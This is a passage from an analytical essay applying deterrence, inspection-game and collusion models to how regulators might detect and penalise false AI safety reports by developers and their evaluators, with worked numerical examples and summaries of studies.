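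Shavell also found that limited assets weaken deterrence less under a negligence rule, where a careful company pays nothing. In an invented example, a company's mistake would cause $100 million of harm, and precautions costing $4 million would reduce the chance of the mistake from 10% to 5%. The precautions are worth taking because they prevent $5 million of expected harm, but the company has only $60 million. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful, so precautions save it 5% of $60 million, or $3 million, and it doesn't take them. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so precautions save it 10% of $60 million, or $6 million, and it takes them. With assets of $30 million, it would be careless under both rules.

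California's ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith, so it works more like the negligence rule. It should give companies of modest means a stronger reason to check their statements than a fine for every error would. But it does nothing to deter a company that lies on purpose and expects to get away with it.

Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), both requirements can improve decisions about risk, but they may also keep out companies that should be in the market but have few assets. Insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful its client is and set the price accordingly. Otherwise, it weakens the client's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. An insurer of AI developers would have to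 judge how honestly they test their models, which is the same problem the regulator faces.

### Who inside the company loses

The discussion so far assumes that the developer is a single decision-maker with one set of gains and losses. In practice, the person who approves a safety report may gain or lose quite different amounts than the company does.

Suppose a manager will receive a $2 million bonus if a model ships this quarter. A false safety report would bring the company $100 million, the chance of detection is 20%, and the fine is $600 million. The company's expected penalty is $120 million, so its shareholders would want an honest report. But if the manager would lose a job worth $5 million on detection, the manager's expected penalty is only $1 million. That is less than the bonus, so the manager gains by lying even though the fine is large enough to deter the company.

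Some economists have argued that it makes no difference whether the law fines the company or its staff, because the company can pass the penalty on through its contracts. It could, for instance, pay the bonus only after five years without a proven misreport. In this example, losing the bonus on detection would not be enough to deter the manager, who would keep $2 million with a probability of 80% and lose $5 million with a probability of 20%, an average gain of $600,000. The company would have to claw back more than the bonus. It could take the manager's shares too, but it can't take more than the manager has, so it couldn't recover $600 million.

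The argument also holds only if the company wants to stop the misreport. If the chief executive wants an early release and controls the contracts, the company will not punish a manager for delivering one. Florida alleges that Sam Altman overruled OpenAI's safety staff, which would be a similar case. If the allegation is true, contracts for junior staff would not have helped, and the penalty would have had to apply to the person who made the decision.

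### Certainty against severity

If offenders care only about the expected penalty, raising the fine is cheaper than catching more of them. Becker pointed out that police and courts use resources, while a fine moves money from the offender to the state. Society could save money by reducing the chance of conviction almost to zero and raising the fine to match. Becker thought that English-speaking countries had followed something like this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they caught few criminals but punished them severely.

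Using a larger fine to make up for a low chance of detection works less well if offenders like risk. A 20% chance of a $500 million fine and a 2% chance of a $5 billion fine both carry an expected penalty of $100 million. A cautious company would fear the rarer, larger fine more, while a company that likes risk would fear it less. Limited assets weaken the rarer fine further. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected penalty would fall from $100 million to $20 million.

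Becker cited early estimates for seven serious crimes across American states. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely or punishment was harsher, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Becker concluded that criminals tend to like risk. That follows if they know the odds and weigh them correctly, but the same pattern would appear if many offenders had only a vague idea of the punishment or didn't think about it at all.

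Later research has mostly supported the emphasis on certainty. In a 2013 review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does, and that lengthening already long prison sentences adds little deterrence. But this evidence is largely about individuals, police and prisons. An AI developer has lawyers who read the penalties in the law, so it may well respond to severity more than an individual offender does.

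One reason to prefer more certain punishment to more severe punishment doesn't depend on psychology. If detection takes away the gain, a higher q raises the chance of losing G as well as the chance of paying F. Suppose G is $100 million, the fine is $1 million and q is 40%. The expected loss from detection is 40% of $101 million, or $40.4 million. Doubling the fine raises it to $40.8 million, while doubling the detection probability raises it to $80.8 million. When fines are as small as California's, a legislature would deter false reports far more by paying for investigators than by raising the fine, provided a proven misreport also takes away the developer's gain.

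### Checking the reassuring reports

A regulator with few staff can raise q where it matters by making the chance of a check depend on what the report says. Robert Townsend developed this idea in 1979 for a lender who cannot see how well a borrower's business is doing. In his solution, the borrower repays a fixed sum, and the lender pays to inspect the accounts only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that inspecting such claims at random is generally better than inspecting all of them.

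*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that audits people who claim benefits or credit. The agency announces in advance how likely it is to audit each kind of claim. In a simple version, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. Someone entitled to the low payment gets 1 by being honest and an average of 2 − 4p by lying, where p is the chance that the agency audits a high claim. Lying is therefore more profitable if the agency audits fewer than a quarter of high claims. Auditing low claims wastes money, because nobody gains by making a false one.

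In the model, everyone is honest when the audit rate is just above a quarter, but everyone entitled to the low payment lies when it is just below. In Das and colleagues' example, where half of the applicants qualify for each payment and an audit costs 1, that small drop in the audit rate can reduce the agency's payoff per applicant from nearly 1.9 to about 0.25. An agency that isn't sure how much people gain by lying would be wise to audit well above the minimum rate.

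A small audit budget makes false reports harder to deter, because each false claim lowers the chance that the others are audited. If everyone makes the high claim, the agency has to spread its audits over all of them. When it can audit no more than a quarter of applicants, universal lying is a stable outcome however it allocates the audits, since no single applicant would gain by becoming honest.

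An AI developer can profit from falsely claiming that a model is safe enough to release, but rarely gains by exaggerating a danger. A regulator looking for misreports should therefore concentrate on reassuring reports, especially those that free the developer from an expensive obligation. For example, OpenAI's position that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy should trigger a check. An alarming report still needs the regulator's attention because of the danger it describes, even if it is unlikely to be false. If a developer stood to gain $100 million from a false reassurance and the fine was $600 million, the regulator would need to catch about 17% of false reassurances to deter them.

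But the regulator would have to check more than 17% of reassuring reports. Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false claim, and an audit of a safety report may not. If audits expose and prove half of the misreports they examine, the regulator must audit a third of reassuring reports. If the fine were only $150 million, the regulator would need to catch 67% of misreports, which it could not do even by auditing every report, because audits would expose only half of them.

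In Das and colleagues' model, raising the penalty never hurts the agency or society. If the penalty doubles, the agency can save money by halving its audits, and everyone who makes a claim behaves as before. This is Becker's argument again, and it requires the agency to keep to the audit rates it announced, even when nearly everyone is honest and the audits find nothing. It also requires liars to be able to pay the larger penalty.

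### Penalties that grow with the lie

A developer can often distort a report slightly instead of choosing between the truth and one big lie. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) studies a company that must declare what mix of tasks its AI system will face. An auditor then tests the system on that mix. If the system handles simple customer queries well and medical questions badly, the company can pass by declaring more simple queries than it expects. deVadoss proposes comparing the declaration with the tasks the system later receives and charging a penalty that grows with the square of the difference.

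Under such a penalty, a company will usually misstate its declaration slightly, however heavy the penalty is. Shifting the declared mix by 0.1% instead of 1% improves the chance of passing by about a tenth as much, but incurs only a hundredth of the penalty. For a small enough shift, the gain therefore exceeds the penalty. A heavier penalty can still limit the size of the misstatement. deVadoss proves an upper limit on the failure rate that a declaration can hide, and this limit halves each time the penalty quadruples.

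To estimate the size of these effects, deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of task. A system was supposed to fail less than 5% of the time, and it passed if it made no more than 11 errors in 400 test cases. The program calculated the most profitable declaration at several penalty weights, where a weight of 1 means the penalty is multiplied by the value of passing the audit.

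| Penalty weight | Companies for which the truth was the best declaration | Chance that a system which fails too often passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 0.2% |

A penalty weight of 5 achieves most of the safety benefit. Doubling the weight from 10 to 20 makes a few more companies honest but hardly changes how many bad systems pass, because the remaining lies are tiny. The median company needed a weight of only 1.33 to report honestly, but one in ten needed more than about 14, and making every company honest would take a weight of 939. deVadoss concludes that a regulator should choose the penalty by how much hidden failure it can tolerate, which seems right.

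The results come from a simulation that involved no company or language model and assumed that every deployer picks the most profitable declaration. The scheme also depends on the regulator, or a cloud provider acting for it, seeing the real tasks. This is plausible for a customer service system, but much less so when the regulator wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon, because the relevant uses are rare and concealed.

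The formula also charges honest companies, because each task belongs to one category and so never exactly matches a declared mix. At a weight of 10, an honest company in the simulation would pay on average almost eight times what it gains by passing the audit. Real companies could leave, an option the simulation did not include. A refund based only on the observed tasks could fix this without affecting the incentive to be honest, since a company could not increase its refund by changing its declaration.

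Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose a design that lets providers stay out of the market. A provider pays a fee to enter and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn based on its system's performance on test data. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider whose system breaks the rules cannot expect to recover the fee. Such a provider chooses to stay out, while one with a good system expects a profit and enters. The design also works with penalties if the provider starts with a credit and the expected penalty for a bad system exceeds that credit.

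In one experiment, the fee was 15 and a licence could pay at most 250. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and the rule forbade relying on the background. A model trained to cope with misleading backgrounds reached the maximum payment as test data accumulated, while an ordinary model that relied on the background never recovered its fee.

Singh and colleagues assume that providers act rationally and that the regulator pays out exactly what the licence promises. Even then, their main theorem rules out a perfect result for many sensible regulations. The design can keep out every bad system and admit every good one only if any random mixture of systems that break the rules also breaks them. (The set of failing systems must also include its own boundary.)

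A checklist can easily violate this condition. Suppose a rule requires a service to refuse more than 80% of dangerous biology requests and the same share of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses 100% of the biology requests and 70% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 85% of each kind and pass, without having improved either model. The regulator can prevent this by failing all such mixtures, but since it sees only the answers, it would also have to fail a company whose single model refuses 85% of each kind.

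## When larger penalties lead to fewer inspections

A regulator that announces a checking rate may not keep to it. If a large fine makes nearly every developer honest, checks rarely find anything, and a regulator with other work to do has a reason to cut them back. Developers who notice this can start lying again. Economists model this problem as the inspection game, in which one party chooses whether to break a rule while an inspector chooses whether to check. In its simplest version, a larger fine leads to fewer checks but doesn't change how often developers lie.

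### Solving the game

A developer decides whether to misreport, and a regulator decides whether to check without knowing what the developer has done. A developer that misreports gains G, which it keeps even if caught, but pays a fine F if the regulator checks. Checking costs the regulator k and always exposes a misreport if there is one. Exposing a misreport is worth r to the regulator. The regulator is honest, so it always collects the fine.

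| | Regulator checks | Regulator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer misreports | Developer gets G − F, regulator gets r − k | Developer gets G, regulator gets 0 |
| Developer is honest | Developer gets 0, regulator gets −k | Both get 0 |

If the fine exceeds the gain from lying (F > G) and catching a lie is worth more to the regulator than a check costs (r > k), no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the developer always lied, the regulator would always check, so the developer would switch to honesty. The regulator would then stop checking, and the developer would go back to lying. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

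To find the checking rate, call it c, look at the developer's choice. A misreport is worth G − cF on average and honesty is worth nothing, so the developer is indifferent when

c = G/F.

To find the share of false reports, call it x, look at the regulator's choice. A check is worth xr − k on average and not checking is worth nothing, so the regulator is indifferent when

x = k/r.

The fine appears only in the formula for how often the regulator checks. Let G = 10, k = 2 and r = 10. With a fine of 50, the regulator checks 20% of reports, and 20% of reports are false. If the fine rises to 100, the regulator checks only 10% of reports, and 20% are still false. The public is slightly worse off because the number of false reports that go unchecked rises from 16 to 18 out of every 100 reports.

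The regulator's payoffs determine how often the developer lies, which seems odd because most people expect the developer's behaviour to depend on its own payoffs. If fewer than 20% of reports were false, a check would cost more than it brought in, and the regulator would stop checking. If more than 20% were false, it would check every report. The rate of false reports can therefore only settle at 20%, where a check breaks even, and the fine doesn't affect that rate.

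By the same reasoning, if a more valuable model doubled the gain G to 20, the regulator would have to check twice as often, but the share of false reports would stay at 20%. Better tests do reduce false reporting. If a check could prove a report false only half the time, it would break even only when 40% of reports were false, so improving the test until it always worked would cut the share of false reports from 40% to 20%.

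Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this game to describe drivers and traffic police, and proved that a larger penalty leaves the rate of violations unchanged and lowers the rate of enforcement. He was criticizing the economic theory of crime that began with Becker, which treats the chance of detection as independent of what people do, like the chance of rain. But policing depends on how many people speed. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

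Rewarding good behaviour fails in the same way in this model, because it too changes only the inspected party's payoffs. Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries and concluded that the way to reduce violations is to change the monitoring agency's payoffs. In the example, halving the cost of a check to 1 or doubling the value of a catch to 20 would cut false reports from 20% to 10%. California's record-keeping rule for redacted documents probably helps by lowering the cost of a check.

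*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) restated the argument as a criticism of both economists and sociologists. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) then reached the same conclusion in a model where neither side is sure of the other's payoffs, and in another where each side has several options. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but there was little early evidence for it. In 1989 Tsebelis relied mainly on the fact that existing studies had found no consistent effect of penalty size, which could also happen if offenders don't know what the penalties are.

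### What the result depends on

Suppose the regulator always checks 20% of reports. With a fine of 50, the expected fine for a misreport is 10, which equals the gain, so the developer is indifferent. With a fine of 100, the expected fine is 20, so the developer does better by reporting honestly. The larger fine deters misreporting, as Becker would have predicted. Tsebelis accepts that this may well happen in the short run, before the police notice that fewer people are speeding. The theory does not predict how long the short run lasts. If a regulator reviews its priorities once every few years, a larger fine could deter misreporting for most of that time.

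The game also assumes that each side chooses without seeing what the other has done. This holds for the regulator, which reads a safety report before deciding whether to check it but cannot see whether it is false. It may not hold for the developer. A developer that learns which of its reports the regulator will check can be honest in that one and lie in the others. The regulator therefore needs to keep the dates of its checks secret, even if it benefits from publishing how often it checks.

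Publishing a rate helps if the regulator can also commit to it, so that it cannot cut the rate later when checks find nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) builds on Michael Maschler's 1966 work, which introduced the idea of an inspector who moves first. The committed inspector follows the same random schedule as an uncommitted one, but the other party obeys the law while any inspections remain. This works because at a checking rate of G/F the developer loses nothing by being honest, and checking slightly more often makes honesty strictly better.

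If r is the harm that a check prevents, the regulator loses an average of 2 per report without commitment, whichever fine applies, because it can either pay 2 for a check or accept a 20% chance of a harm of 10. With commitment, every report is honest and the regulator pays only for the checks, which cost just over 0.4 per report with a fine of 50 and just over 0.2 with a fine of 100. The larger fine is useful again because the regulator needs fewer checks to keep reports honest.

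An inspector who gets credit only for catching false reports would not want to commit to an inspection rate. Such an inspector breaks even in the mixed equilibrium but would be worse off after committing, because the checks would still cost money and there would be no false reports to catch. Commitment therefore has to come from someone who values honest reports for their own sake, such as a legislature.

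Tsebelis argued that the paradox survives when the police move first, because if they patrol more than the equilibrium rate, everyone obeys the law and the police then want to patrol less. This argument assumes that the police are free to cut back. A police force bound by law to a patrol schedule could not cut back even if it wanted to, and drivers who knew that would keep to the speed limit.

Commitment is harder when the regulator can make only a few inspections. In von Stengel's model, the inspected party sees each inspection and can count how many are left. Suppose a developer releases two models a year, the regulator can make one inspection, and a developer found lying loses four times what the lie would have earned. By von Stengel's formula, the regulator should inspect the first release with a probability of one in six. But if it does, the developer knows no inspections are left and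 can safely lie about the second release. A regulator that watches several developers could avoid this by drawing all its inspections from one pool, provided each developer learns only about its own inspections.

The paradox also needs r to stay the same when F changes. In Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, the inspector keeps the fine and also suffers a loss, equal to the offender's profit, whenever a violation escapes. An offender who gets caught loses that profit. The violation rate is then

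x = k/(λ(G + F)),

where λ is the chance that an inspection exposes a violation. With λ = 1 and the other numbers as before, raising the fine from 50 to 100 lowers the violation rate from 3.3% to 1.8%. So the fine deters, but only because it pays the inspector to look. An agency that lived on fines would also have a reason to punish honest errors. A milder version is more likely, in which a larger fine brings the regulator more publicity. The value of a catch would then rise with the fine, though perhaps not by much.

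Finally, anyone is unlikely to randomize this precisely. At the equilibrium, a developer earns the same on average whether it lies always, never or one time in five, so it has no reason to choose one in five. Tsebelis answers that the percentages can describe a large population whose members have slightly different payoffs, none of whom has to act at random. That works for drivers, but with only five AI developers, a 20% rate could mean four honest companies and one that always lies. A regulator that kept separate records for each company would soon find the liar and could then concentrate its checks there.

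### Learning by imitation

The equilibrium is more plausible if people can reach it by trial and error. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, by Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), models citizens and inspectors who sometimes copy a randomly chosen peer who did better. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection cycle. Crime rises, inspectors become active, crime falls, inspectors lose interest, and crime rises again. Averaged over a cycle, the crime rate is exactly k/r, so the penalty still has no effect on it. A very large penalty even raises the peaks in crime, because inspection falls so low that almost everyone turns to crime before inspection recovers.

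In small populations, chance eventually pushes the cycle into a state where everyone in a group behaves the same way. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, with 1,000 citizens, 100 inspectors and half the citizens starting as criminals. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very large. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain from crime, and survived most often at penalties in between. Ishikawa and Fontanari conclude that high penalties suppress crime and that this resolves the paradox.

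That conclusion depends heavily on the model's rule for copying peers. The chance of copying a peer equals the difference in payoffs divided by the largest difference possible for anyone, citizen or inspector. A huge penalty for citizens therefore makes inspectors slow to change their habits, and Ishikawa and Fontanari give this as a reason why crime dies out. There is no obvious reason why a regulator's staff would learn more slowly when developers face larger fines. Crime also cannot return in the model once it has died out, because nobody is left to copy, whereas a real developer can think of lying without seeing anyone else do it.

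When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the penalty again has no effect, and the outcome depends on the initial crime rate. If that rate is below k/r, inspectors quickly give up and crime takes over, but if it is above k/r, they all inspect and crime disappears. Ishikawa and Fontanari suggest that this could count as a new paradox. These population results don't transfer easily to AI, which has only a handful of developers, but the one about rare inspectors illustrates how a regulator that starts work while most reports are honest could dismantle its checks before it needs them.

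Engineers have met the same trade-off when training AI models to check each other. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one model answers a question and another decides whether to audit the answer. Heavier punishment for a bad answer lowers the equilibrium rate of auditing and leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. The researchers had a separate program keep adjusting both models' rewards during training, which reduced hallucinations on programming tests by as much as 52%. A legislature cannot change payoffs that often, but it could review an inspector's budget and targets every year.

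Agarwal and colleagues also include the inspector's loss from raising a false alarm, which the simple game leaves out. If an inspector who audits an honest report loses 5 on top of the usual 2, the equilibrium share of false reports rises from 20% to 47%.

### Laboratory tests

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the paradox on 196 people. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe the design in detail. Subjects at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from each other, and the other half became inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. Everyone played 30 rounds with changing partners, 15 with a penalty of 6 points and 15 with a penalty of 25. The low penalty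 came first in one experiment and second in the other.

The theory predicts that half the subjects will steal under either penalty, since k/r is 5/10. The inspection rate should fall from 5/6, or 83%, to 5/25, or 20%. The observed figures below are ranges covering the middle half of the rounds.

| Condition | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
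| Low penalty, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| High penalty, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High penalty, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Low penalty, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

The higher penalty reduced inspection, as Tsebelis would expect, but it also reduced theft. In an early analysis that Rauhut presented in 2006, theft fell by about 21 percentage points and inspection by about 15. Inspectors cut back much too little under the high penalty. They still inspected far more often than the 20% at which theft breaks even, so thieves lost points on average. At an inspection rate of 35%, a thief gained 5 points and lost an average of 8.75 to penalties. Even so, more than a third of subjects typically still stole, so the thieves were not calculating very carefully either.

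Rauhut and Junker tried to explain the pattern with simulated players who learn from their own experience. When these players always chose the option that looked best to them, their average behaviour matched the theory, and the penalty had no effect on theft. When random noise made up about half the weight in each decision, they behaved much like the real subjects. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational, contrary to the usual view that it works only on people who calculate.

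This result may not apply to AI companies. The amount of noise is just the value that best fitted the data, and the stakes were tiny, especially for inspectors, who paid 10 cents for an inspection and earned 20 cents for a catch. Players with so little to lose may not bother to adjust. A developer's lawyers and a regulator's managers have more time, and more money at stake, so they could come closer to the equilibrium than students do. If so, the laboratory results overstate how much a larger fine would deter developers once the regulator had adjusted.

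*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for following it, and found that fines were effective. This is weaker evidence against Tsebelis than it seems, because in the paper's version standard theory also predicts that fines will deter violations and bonuses will encourage them. Those predictions make sense if the authority collects the fine and pays the bonus. A larger fine then makes checking more profitable, as in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model, and a larger bonus makes checking an honest person more expensive.

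### Repeated meetings

In most of these models and in Rauhut's experiment, the two sides meet only once or as strangers. Critics raised this early on. William Bianco argued in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990) that the game should be repeated. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) nevertheless judged that Tsebelis's main criticism of decision theory still held after the commentaries.

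In another experiment, *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game*, Nosenzo and colleagues studied a repeated version of the game. An employee could work or shirk, and an employer could inspect or not. Together they earned most when the employee worked and the employer didn't inspect. When employers could punish or reward only after inspecting, punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally well. When employers could use them without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards.

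An AI regulator is closer to the employer who must inspect before punishing. The other employers could judge an employee by the payoffs of the round, but a regulator that skips a check may never learn whether the report was true, so it cannot safely reward a developer for honesty. Repetition can still help the regulator commit to checking. If developers can see how often it has checked, skipping checks this year will make them more likely to lie next year, so a regulator that cares about next year's reports has a reason to keep checking.

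### The game with few staff

The mixed equilibrium exists only if the fine exceeds the gain and the regulator has enough staff to inspect at the equilibrium rate. Neither condition is certain to hold in AI. For example, California's maximum fine for one violation is far smaller than the likely gain from an early release. A larger fine would help here because companies are not yet deterred, so the regulator would have no reason to respond by inspecting less.

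Staff shortages have a similar effect. With G = 10 and F = 50 again, the regulator needs to check 20% of reports. If it has only enough engineers to check 15%, a misreport is worth 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 2.5, and every developer lies. Raising the fine to 100 lowers the necessary rate to 10%, which is within the regulator's capacity, and the share of false reports falls from 100% to 20%. Raising the fine again to 200 halves the number of checks but leaves the share of false reports at 20%. An understaffed regulator can therefore reduce false reports by raising fines until its engineers can make the necessary checks, after which larger fines only reduce inspections.

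Whether the regulator keeps its spare engineers on inspections matters more than the next increase in the fine. If it kept them all and checked 15% of reports with a fine of 100, the expected fine for a false report would be 15, and every developer would do better to be honest. But technical staff are useful elsewhere, and it is easy to cut the budget of a testing unit that has found nothing for three years. Inspections could therefore fall without anyone deciding to tolerate false reports.

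The value of a catch is the hardest number to estimate. If a $1 million check could prevent $1 billion of harm, and the regulator counted all of that harm, k/r would be 0.1% and false reports would be very rare. But the official who orders the check bears almost none of the harm and may suffer politically for investigating a popular company and finding nothing. For that official, k/r could easily be 20% or more.

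These uncertainties make a legal duty to check more attractive than leaving the decision to the regulator. Illinois comes closest to such a duty, because its annual audits will take place however honest the developers seem. California lets its attorney general decide when to investigate, which is much more like the inspection game. But the Illinois law can guarantee only that an audit happens. The auditor still decides how thoroughly to check, and one who expects to find nothing has the same reason to save effort as a regulator who expects every report to be true.

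## When developer and evaluator agree on a false report

A careful auditor who finds a serious problem can still agree, openly or tacitly, to hide it in return for something of value from the developer. Economists call this collusion. It complicates the case for larger fines, because some fines make a developer willing to pay more for silence. A regulator could collude too, but we assume for now that it is honest.

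### The three-level model

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) added a supervisor to the principal-agent model, between the principal and the agent. In one example, a worker makes parts, and a production engineer checks a sample and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the worker and the engineer can't make private deals, the owner can pay the engineer a flat wage, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two will agree on whichever report brings them the most money and share it. In this example, the owner would then do better not to hire an engineer.

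The engineer in that draft can forge evidence. In the version that Tirole published in 1986, the supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it, which is closer to an AI evaluator's position. Suppose an evaluator gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. The transcript would be hard to fake, because the regulator could ask the model the same questions. But the evaluator can leave the transcript out and report finding nothing, which is also what an honest evaluator would report if they had been unlucky and failed to get the explanation.

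An arrangement is collusion-proof if the developer and the evaluator have nothing to gain from a private deal. The simplest way to achieve this is to pay the evaluator at least as much for a proven bad result as the developer would pay to hide it. Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof arrangements, because it could write the outcome of any secret deal into the official contract.

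Rewards on that scale are expensive. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*. The agent would pay a bribe as large as its loss from a true report, so the principal has to match that whole amount and ends up no better off. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), they point out that the reward also goes to honest auditors, who would have refused the bribe anyway. The principal may therefore do better to tolerate some collusion.

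### When silence pays

The threat of a penalty reduces the reward needed to keep an evaluator honest. Let D be what the developer loses if the evaluator truthfully reports a bad result, and R the evaluator's reward for doing so. If they instead agree on a false report, someone proves it false with probability q, in which case the developer pays a penalty F₁ and the evaluator pays F₂.

Silence is worth D − qF₁ to the developer, so it will pay no more than that. The evaluator gives up R and risks F₂, so it will accept no less than R + qF₂. A price that suits both exists if

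D > R + q(F₁ + F₂).

The developer and evaluator jointly gain from collusion when the developer's loss from a true report exceeds the evaluator's reward for honesty plus q times the two parties' combined penalties for a false one. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) derives the same condition for an offender who bribes a police officer.

The condition doesn't depend on how the law divides the penalty between the developer and the evaluator, as long as each can pay its share. Moving $10 million of the penalty from the evaluator to the developer lowers both the most the developer will offer and the least the evaluator will accept by the same amount. A law like California's, which fines only developers, could therefore deter collusion as effectively as one that fined both parties, if the fine were large enough.

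Suppose a true report would delay a launch and cost the developer $100 million. A false report has a 20% chance of being detected, in which case the developer and evaluator would pay a combined $600 million in penalties. The evaluator gets no reward for honesty. Lying would save the two parties $100 million but cost them an expected $120 million, so they report honestly. The legislature then adds a $50 million fine for building an unsafe model. A true report now costs the developer $150 million, which is more than the expected penalty for lying, so the two parties gain by colluding.

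| What the law does | Developer's loss from a true report | Expected penalties for a false one | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes only lying | $100 million | $120 million | Honest report |
| Adds a $50 million fine for the unsafe model | $150 million | $120 million | Collusion |
| Also levies that fine if someone exposes the lie | $150 million | $130 million | Collusion |
| Also imposes the delay if someone exposes the lie | $150 million | $150 million | Both parties break even |

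A true report always triggers the fine for an unsafe model, while a false one triggers it at most one time in five. A penalty for bad results therefore increases what the developer and evaluator can gain from a false report, while a penalty for lying reduces it. To make honesty the better choice again, the legislature would have to raise the combined penalties for lying from $600 million to more than $750 million, or to more than $700 million if exposure also triggers the fine for the unsafe model. Alternatively, it could reward the evaluator with just over $30 million, or just over $20 million in the second case.

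In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a high reward for reporting offences also encourages officers to frame innocent people or threaten to do so. An AI evaluator that can't invent evidence has fewer ways to make false accusations, but it could still describe an ambiguous result in alarming terms if it were rewarded for bad news.

A legislature can create this problem without imposing a fine. The power to take a model off the market, which the US government has used against Anthropic, also raises D, as does any rule that requires expensive safeguards after a bad result.

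### Should the law still punish unsafe models?

Fines for unsafe AI models can still improve safety when evaluators are corrupt. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the bribe is a share of the fine, so a larger fine makes an offence more expensive even for people who always bribe their way out. In their numerical example, offenders face an 11% chance of detection and a fine of $10,000, which would deter any offence worth less than $1,100 to the offender if officers were honest. But officers take bribes of $7,000 instead of reporting offenders, and they extort the same amount from some innocent people. This lowers the threshold to $539, though it still rises with the fine.

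A $50 million fine for unsafe models could therefore give a developer a reason to build more carefully but also make its reports less honest. That trade may be good if the regulator can detect danger in other ways, but it is bad if the regulator relies on the reports to decide which models need safeguards.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the fine for the offence should be as large as the offender can pay. *Information, Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Jellal, 2002) shows that this needn't be true if offenders don't know how much a particular officer fears exposure. Some officers then refuse the bribe, but a larger fine makes offenders willing to offer more, so fewer officers refuse.

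An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose exposure would cost evaluators between $0 and $10 million in shame and lost career prospects, with every amount equally likely. The detection probability is 20%, and the penalties for lying total $30 million. By Garoupa and Jellal's formula, 30% of evaluators would collude if the fine for a bad result were $9 million, and 50% would if it were $10 million. Adding $2 million to the penalties for lying would lower that 50% to 40%.

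Garoupa and Jellal find that the fine for the offence should be below the maximum when corruption is more expensive to detect than the offence. This is probably true of AI safety. A good evaluator may find a dangerous ability in a few weeks, but proving that an evaluator found one and hid it could require internal messages or a whistleblower.

Penalties for collusion can also discourage inspectors from looking for violations. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and find that a larger penalty for corruption may increase pollution. An inspector who hopes for a bribe has a reason to look for violations, and may stop looking once bribes become too risky. An evaluator paid a flat fee could likewise decide that it is safest not to look for bad results. Mookherjee and Png still think society should eliminate bribery, because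 it is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors.

### What an outside auditor adds

In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993), shareholders can check on a manager using internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may include random external audits. A developer's own testers, or a contractor that depends on the developer, resemble the internal auditors, and a well-run government institute might serve as an external one.

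Random outside checks deter collusion by raising q. In the example with $150 million at stake and $600 million in combined penalties for lying, honesty is more profitable once q exceeds 25%. Kofman and Lawarrée also find that the harshest possible punishment for the manager isn't the best one, because it raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. This holds even if there is no limit on what the manager can pay.

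In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, outside auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that auditing more often brings no benefit when auditors can conceal evidence but not forge it. For AI, this suggests that giving evaluators better access to a model may help more than having them test it more often.

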